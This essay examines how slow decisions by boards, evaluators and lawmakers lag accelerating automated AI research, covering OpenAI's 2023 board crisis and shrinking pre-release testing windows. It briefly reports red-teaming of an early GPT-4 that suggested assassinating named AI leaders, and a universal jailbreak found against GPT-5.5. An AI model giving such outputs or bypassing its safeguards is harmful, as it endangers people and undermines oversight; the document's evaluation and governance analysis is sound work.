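# Decision delay in AI governance when research moves faster than boards, safety committees and governments

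## Why AI research could move faster than the people who must decide about it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems increasingly use those systems to build the next ones. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, now write most of these companies' code, run experiments and look for faults in them. This is usually called automated AI research, meaning AI research and development in which AI systems do most of the work. It matters for governance because research produces findings that require decisions. For example, if a model under development turns out to be able to break into computer networks, someone must decide whether to continue the work and under what safeguards. If such findings come faster but the people who must respond meet and legislate at the same pace as before, research will have advanced further by the time each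 response takes effect.

Decisions about AI research involve several kinds of body. A company's board of directors oversees its management and can dismiss the chief executive. Some AI companies also have a safety committee, a smaller group of directors or senior staff that reviews a model's risks before release or before a training run (the computation, often lasting months, that produces the model). Outside the company, evaluators test models and report what they find. Evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research organisation, can only advise. Regulators are public authorities that can issue binding orders to a company within the limits of a statute.

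Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index report*, describes governance frameworks and evaluation methods as "struggling to match the pace of the technology" in its ninth edition. Going beyond that impression requires measuring both the delay in decisions and the speed of research.

### Decision latency

Decision latency is the time from the first available sign that a decision is needed to when the decision takes effect. It includes any time before someone in charge sees the sign. It has four parts. Somebody has to notice the sign, and the news then has to reach a person or body with the authority to act. That person or body deliberates, and staff then carry out the decision. This last part may take minutes if it means revoking access to a model, and much longer if it means rebuilding the systems the research runs on. The parts add up, so a board gains little by deliberating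 for only an hour if the warning took two months to reach it.

An acceleration in AI research is hard to notice when the sign is a trend. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The company meets it when its AI progress runs at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is the plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took public evidence from the same week to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

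A second case shows how long such a judgement can take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold by that date. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later.

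Outsiders are in an even worse position, because what the public knows about automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

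### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose research runs at *s* times its old pace and a decision takes a time *L*. The progress that accumulates before the decision takes effect, measured in time at the old pace, is then

*P* = *s* × *L*.

If a board meets every 45 days and a warning sign appears just after a meeting, 45 days of research progress will happen before the directors meet again. If research moved ten times faster, the same wait would allow 450 days of progress at the old pace, or about 15 months. To limit that to 45 days' worth, the board would have to act within four and a half days.

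This simple formula can mislead. In it, *s* must be the speed-up of AI progress as a whole. If agents write code ten times as fast but progress depends mostly on something else, *s* stays near 1. The formula also assumes a constant pace. If the pace rises during the wait, *s* has to be added up day by day, because multiplying the delay by the starting pace gives too low a figure. Finally, more progress does not necessarily mean more danger. Fifteen months of progress might contain nothing that needs a board's attention, or several such things at once, in which case the directors would face a queue of decisions as well as a delay.

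### How fast the research goes now

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their own research in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000.

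Running time is a rough measure of progress, and OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind these numbers. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each active experimenter ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and delays in those decisions are what matter here.

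Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

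None of this gives *s* directly. METR made the best attempt to estimate it, spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR said this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

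Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, contrasted Anthropic's own benchmarks, which showed a recent speed-up in AI capabilities, with independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which showed none as of August 2026. A doubling at Anthropic is still the best single guess, but there are grounds for preferring a factor of 1.4.

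Researchers also disagree about how much productivity must rise to speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up researchers' labour fivefold would probably be enough, and that a fortyfold speedup would much more than double progress. The disagreement matters to anyone trying to notice the trend early, because labour savings become visible inside a company before better models do.

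### Where the tenfold pace comes from

The figure of ten in the board example comes from Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, the larger workforce makes better AI systems, and these enlarge the workforce again. Software improvements alone can drive this loop, because a company can use an improved system almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

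The AI research workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

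Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so sustaining the same rate of improvement takes more and more effort. *r* is roughly the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of effort. If *r* is 2, effort that grows by 10% a year improves software by about 20% a year. Once AI does all the research, better software adds to the research effort. If *r* is below 1, the added effort doesn't keep up with the rising difficulty, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

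In symbols, let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective research labour. The model is

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find; *r* is λ/β. Under full automation *E* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data in three subfields of AI research, and their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.

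Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for software improvements in training, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would therefore be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation, and what now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

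Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for *r* in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three the data are compatible with progress that fades. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some gains that the estimates attribute to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case the true *r* is lower. Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

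The equation also fails when extended far enough. Beyond the tenfold mark, it implies infinitely many more doublings in about seven weeks, which is impossible because some problems must be solved in order and hardware runs only so fast. Chan and colleagues note that economists have validated models of this family against growth of a few percent a year. The tenfold pace is best read as what happens if the historical pattern holds and nothing else slows research, though several things might.

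### What could hold the pace down

The most immediate of these is compute, the computing power that experiments use. A million automated researchers would mostly wait if they had no machines to test their ideas on. The limited data available suggest that software progress alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results well, but not always. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

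Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a machine can check the answers. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, but far less of biology can.

Tasks that resist automation also slow research. When one stage of a process speeds up, the next slowest stage limits the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this as its model Claude produced more code and human review of that code became the constraint, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is awkward for governance because the slow step is people checking the machines' work, and a company in a hurry has a motive to reduce that checking.

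Some training runs also currently take three months or more. If each advance requires a run that long, a board that meets every 45 days can meet twice between advances. But developers can improve an existing model repeatedly with further training, and more efficient methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach can shorten the wait between advances.

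*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the more general objection that finding out how the world works takes time, however intelligent the investigator. Luuk simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick a productive hypothesis, but each test takes the same time for every agent. Under these rules, an agent that picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. When each test took a hundred times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting.

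The simulation assumes a fixed testing time, so the result partly restates that assumption. The point is still strong against predictions of sudden breakthroughs in medicine or manufacturing. It is weaker against fast AI research, where tests are computations and cheaper computation shortens them. Luuk accepts that the point is weaker for purely digital domains in general.

These frictions could mean that full automation merely continues the present trend, a possibility that IFP takes seriously. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A pace two to three times the old one requires little beyond what METR has already measured, while a tenfold pace requires full automation, a favourable *r* and enough compute at the same time.

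### The calendars of boards and lawmakers

Boards of large American listed companies meet seven or eight times a year on average, so the gap between meetings is about 45 days. This schedule is more a habit than a legal limit. In a crisis, directors confer by telephone at short notice or act by unanimous written consent. But someone has to tell them there is a crisis, so the schedule matters most for slow trends and for warnings whose importance is in doubt.

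Lawmaking has longer minimum times. When a US federal agency writes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes comments for a month or two, responds to them and publishes a final rule. A major rule must then generally wait 60 days before it takes effect. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", but the ordinary process takes at least months, not counting drafting or lawsuits. The time from proposing a statute to applying it varies widely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models, the class that includes chatbots, began to apply in August 2025.

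The table applies the formula to these delays, using METR's lower and central figures for Anthropic and the tenfold pace of Chan and colleagues.

| Delay | Length | Progress at 1.4 times the old pace | At 2 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two board meetings | 45 days | 2 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| From the date of Anthropic's July models to METR's published review | 113 days | 5 months | 7 months | 3 years |
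| SB 53, from introduction to legal force | 12 months | 17 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 51 months | 6 years | 8.5 years | 42 years |

The largest entries are calculations, not forecasts, because *r* must at some point fall below 1 as progress runs into physical limits. The column for a doubled pace matters more because it may already describe one company. At that pace, three months' worth of progress would happen between board meetings, which is still tolerable, but a law on the European timetable would arrive more than eight years' worth of progress after its first draft. Chan and colleagues conclude that work on legal and institutional safeguards, which "can take years to establish", has to begin before the acceleration starts.

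Whether slow decisions favour the research depends largely on the default rule, meaning what happens if nobody decides in time. If work must wait for permission, delay holds the research back. In one version of Luuk's simulation, ten of the hundred steps required an authorisation that took extra time, and the highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The faster the agent, the larger the share of its time it spent waiting. If work may continue until somebody stops it, each day of delay adds *s* days of progress.

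## What OpenAI's board was not told in 2022 and 2023

Directors can only decide on matters brought to them, in most companies by the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days. Former directors and executives, several of them under oath, have since said that news reached the board slowly and by chance.

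### Why directors depend on the people they oversee

Managers write the papers for a board meeting, propose the agenda and pick the employees who present, so executives largely choose what directors hear about and when. They also choose the wording, and directors tend to ask fewer questions about a product described as a "research preview" than about one described as a launch. Most directors have other jobs and give a board a few hundred hours a year. They usually have no staff of their own and cannot log in to the company's systems to check what they have read. Economists call this difference between what managers and directors know an information asymmetry.

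No board could read everything, so even a scrupulous executive must leave things out, but the executive choosing what to report may also be embarrassed by it. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled this problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but a well-informed board also interferes more, and an independent board interferes most of all. The chief executive may therefore tell an independent board less than a friendly one. On this reasoning, making a board more independent can leave it less informed, at least where the chief executive is its main source.

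In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must at least try, in good faith, to set up a system to keep them informed of the central risks of the business. The court let a shareholder's suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Managers had received positive tests for the bacterium over several years, but no procedure required them to pass the results to the board.

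OpenAI's board depended on its executives more than most boards do. It governed a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, and it had a duty to the non-profit's mission and no shareholders to answer to. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure relied on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. By November 2023, three of the six directors were executives: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

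### A product launch and a test in India

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on the board, later told a podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the account under oath in a video deposition, which jurors saw in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and others of betraying its non-profit mission. Toner said the news had not surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026).

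Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so there is reason for some caution about her evidence, but on this point it agrees with Toner's.

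The dispute is over whether the board needed to know. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who became directors after the crisis, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024, pointing out that ChatGPT had started as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable defence of Altman's good faith, as few people at OpenAI expected the product to take off as it did. But it is a weaker defence of an arrangement in which directors hear only what executives consider important, because the directors then cannot correct executives who honestly misjudge what is important.

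Nathan Labenz was given early access in 2022 to test GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. When he played the part of an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A later version that OpenAI expected to refuse unsafe requests still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalls taking his worries to a director who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. The director asked the company about him and was told he had been indiscreet. OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme. This is only Labenz's account, and he supported the eventual launch. But if it is accurate, the director could check his complaint about OpenAI's management only by asking the managers themselves.

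The test in India was more serious than the release of ChatGPT because OpenAI had a rule that covered it. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint review body of OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, was supposed to approve new models before users got them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, without first getting that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had and that the review came only afterwards. The company was open about its general preference for trying products on the public. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf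 Mehdi as saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" in February 2023.

How the directors found out is less certain, because the fullest account comes from a journalist, not sworn evidence. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that an OpenAI employee stopped a director in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked whether she knew about the skipped review, which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned during the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found an approval for only one.

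By Kokotajlo's account, the review body did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely once it learned of the test, and the new Bing went public in February 2023. The default favoured Microsoft, because the test would continue unless somebody intervened, and the directors didn't know about it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, counts the India episode among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. If the episode did contribute, it took most of a year to do so.

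### From first doubts to dismissal

The board waited so long partly because each incident looked small. Fortune reports that Toner attributed the delay to Altman always having a convenient excuse when directors raised a concern. As with a gradual trend, no single event forces a board in this position to decide. Toner also said that Altman often gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* quotes her as saying it was "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked. She said the directors were seriously discussing whether to dismiss him by October 2023.

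Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for a year or more, and had waited for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. In the autumn of 2023 he sent a 52-page memo to the three directors who did not work for the company: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In it he alleged that Altman had a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from the rest of the board because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

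Murati also testified at the trial, where she accused Altman of sowing chaos and distrust among the senior staff. Hagey describes one incident behind such complaints, in which Altman told Murati that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that impression. Murati could easily ask the lawyer because she worked there every day, but the outside directors would learn of such a discrepancy only if someone like her chose to tell them.

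On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to remove Altman, and the company announced that Murati would be interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The directors had consulted almost nobody. Toner testified, as Lopatto reported, that the board did not give Altman or Brockman a chance to tell his side, look at their personnel files, or take advice from Microsoft or any other investor. The secrecy had a purpose, given what Sutskever feared, but it also meant that no one had tested the evidence before the board relied on it.

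The following day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could take in OpenAI's staff. He testified that he could not get a clear answer from the board about its reasons for removing Altman and called the affair "amateur city", according to California Insider. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Some signed without enthusiasm for Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati and Sutskever also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board.

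Altman denies being a habitual deceiver. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that on the witness stand he portrayed Musk as having wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk's lawyers used the former directors' statements to attack Altman's credibility, so they had a strong incentive to play the jury the most damaging passages. When one of the lawyers told Altman that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

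Toner had co-written a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed from the board. Altman later conceded that he should have handled a dispute with a former director with more grace, but he did not concede that he had lied.

### Late knowledge, and a decision that did not hold

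The board failed in two ways. First, it learned of events late. The dismissal came 352 days after the release of ChatGPT, and the India test was even earlier. Second, when the board did act, its decision took effect the same afternoon but lasted less than a week.

Some of the evidence on both failures comes from WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to review the affair. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or warning to the people most affected, and had not foreseen that the decision would destabilise the company. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had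 found that concerns about AI safety did not make it necessary to replace Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

This contradicts Toner less than it may seem to. She mainly complained that the directors could not tell whether the safety processes worked, and a board in that position may lose trust in its chief executive without identifying a dangerous product. But OpenAI released only the summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the testimony. The directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

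There is a good case that better reporting would have helped a great deal. If the directors had heard of the India test in its first week, they could have asked Microsoft to suspend it, or ordered that every approval from the Deployment Safety Board come to them in writing. Nobody would have resigned over such modest steps. Because the news came late and piecemeal, the complaints built up until dismissing Altman looked like the only adequate response. Regular reporting would also have left a record that the board could show to staff and investors. Instead, the directors had a secret memo assembled largely from one executive's screenshots, and they gave the public no examples of what Altman had failed to tell them.

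Yet the directors knew about the skipped review for months before they acted, and did not use that knowledge to stop anything. By November they had 52 pages of allegations and a clear legal right to dismiss Altman. The dismissal still failed, because the employees could leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many employees also stood to lose money, since the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. More accurate briefings would not have changed any of that. A board also needs a successor who will stay, reasons it can state publicly, and some assurance that its largest investor will not undo the decision within days. Better reporting would have dealt with most of the board's failure to act on the skipped review, but only part of its failure to make the dismissal last.

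### Ways around the chief executive

If a chief executive filters what the board hears, the simplest remedy is to require someone else to report to it too. Company law has a precedent in accounting. After a series of frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires and oversees the outside auditor. An AI company could similarly have its head of safety meet the board regularly without other executives present, and allow only the directors to dismiss that person. OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee of directors, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board, but both bodies still depend on somebody bringing them the facts. Even with direct access to the board, the head of safety would need the other executives' cooperation every day, so a report that embarrassed them would make the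 job harder even if they could not dismiss its author.

A whistleblower channel lets any employee bypass their manager. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to offer an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone the employee has accused. That exclusion is well designed, but the quarterly minimum is weaker because three months can pass before directors hear of a disclosure. These channels also depend on an employee recognising that something is wrong and accepting some personal risk, which is more likely when a review is skipped than when a model's behaviour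 changes gradually.

The newest remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testers would want this access. Some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it in-house, often long before release. These risks also depend on procedures that nobody can examine by testing the model alone, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every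 place where the model runs.

Anthropic followed the commitment with two arrangements. In September it announced one with the consulting firm Accenture, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it said that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian journalist, gives the fullest account of the terms. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training and follow the company's decisions about building and deploying them. An evaluator with that access could have noticed that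 a test in India lacked approval, without having to learn of it through a chance meeting in a corridor.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to block publication. The company can still demand that METR remove information in categories fixed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic had a broader right to remove information from METR's November assessment of AI research at the company, when it could redact anything not already public. It used that right to withhold information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR. METR could still publish its disagreement with Anthropic over whether models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

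Other evaluators may get less freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for a rival at the same time. The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since details of how a model learns are valuable to competitors, but evaluators often need those details to explain a risk. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators.

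Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic pays Accenture, which raises a similar doubt about Accenture's independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding preferable. METR's public dissent over the threshold is some evidence that it is independent, but the objection about its authority holds as long as its access is voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which could answer that objection.

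In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries instead that there are no settled standards for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as there are for auditing a company's accounts. Until there are, an evaluator's verdict is largely a matter of judgement, and other researchers can improve on it only if they see the evidence. This is a strong argument for publishing more, but it matters less for a skipped review, which a competent outsider can confirm from the company's own records.

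Embedded evaluators would let someone independent learn of a problem sooner. Since they can only advise, the benefit depends on how quickly they can reach someone with the power to halt a test or a release. The terms reported in October concern publication, which took METR nearly four months for Anthropic's July models. If a test were already running on the public, an evaluator would need permission to call a director the same day.

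## How testing time before a model's release has shrunk

Most outside evaluators still test models remotely, usually over a connection to the developer's servers. They get access shortly before release and have until the release date to find faults. This testing window limits how much anyone can find before a decision is due. If a fault takes three weeks to find and the window is one week, the company will decide on the release without knowing about it.

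### The early record, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its faults. It spent about six months on testing and safety work before releasing the model in March 2023. Some members of the public used GPT-4 midway through this period, in an unapproved test that Microsoft ran in India. The long testing period gave testers time to find problems that were slow to emerge, and one of them later told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing.

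OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside red-teamers had been using versions of the model since early March, more than two months before release. Both timelines can be true, because the red-teamers worked with unfinished versions and the tests for catastrophic risks came at the end.

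By September 2024, METR had only six days of access to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and twelve days to a smaller version. The blogger miclchen collected these access dates and most of the later ones from developers' and evaluators' own reports for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to search and checking some entries by hand.

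### Days and weeks since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

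The table shows what developers and evaluators have disclosed since then, and also includes two models from just before the story. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological threats.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
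| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access for 28 days, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
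| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June and July 2026 | Four private red teams | 23 days before a limited release, 36 before the general one |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

Testing time fell most between GPT-4 and early 2025. It has followed no steady trend since then, and evaluators had longer with GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 than with GPT-4.5. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the drop, because its six months cover all the testing and safety work after training, while most of the later figures cover one evaluator's access. For many models, nobody has disclosed a figure.

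Testing windows are still short by the EU's standard. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Only the windows for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 were that long. GPT-5.6's would have been too short if OpenAI had opened the model to everyone on 26 June, as it had planned before the US government asked for a limited release first.

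The last row shows zero because Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, a government institute that had worked with the company on earlier models. The Financial Times reported the refusal and said that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. METR also tested the model, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own assessment of how much the model could speed up AI research.

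Returning to six-month tests would be hard with the present release schedule. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. At that rate, the company would release three more models during a six-month test of one.

### Why more testers cannot replace time

A company could hire ten evaluators and have them work at the same time. This would help with independent questions, such as whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent and whether it can break into a bank. It would help less when the result of one test determines what to test next.

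With GPT-5.5, for example, it took AISI six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden subjects. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and found, in its own red-teaming, that the new configuration blocked the serious hacking jailbreaks it had confirmed. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* explains that AISI was unable to test that final configuration properly.

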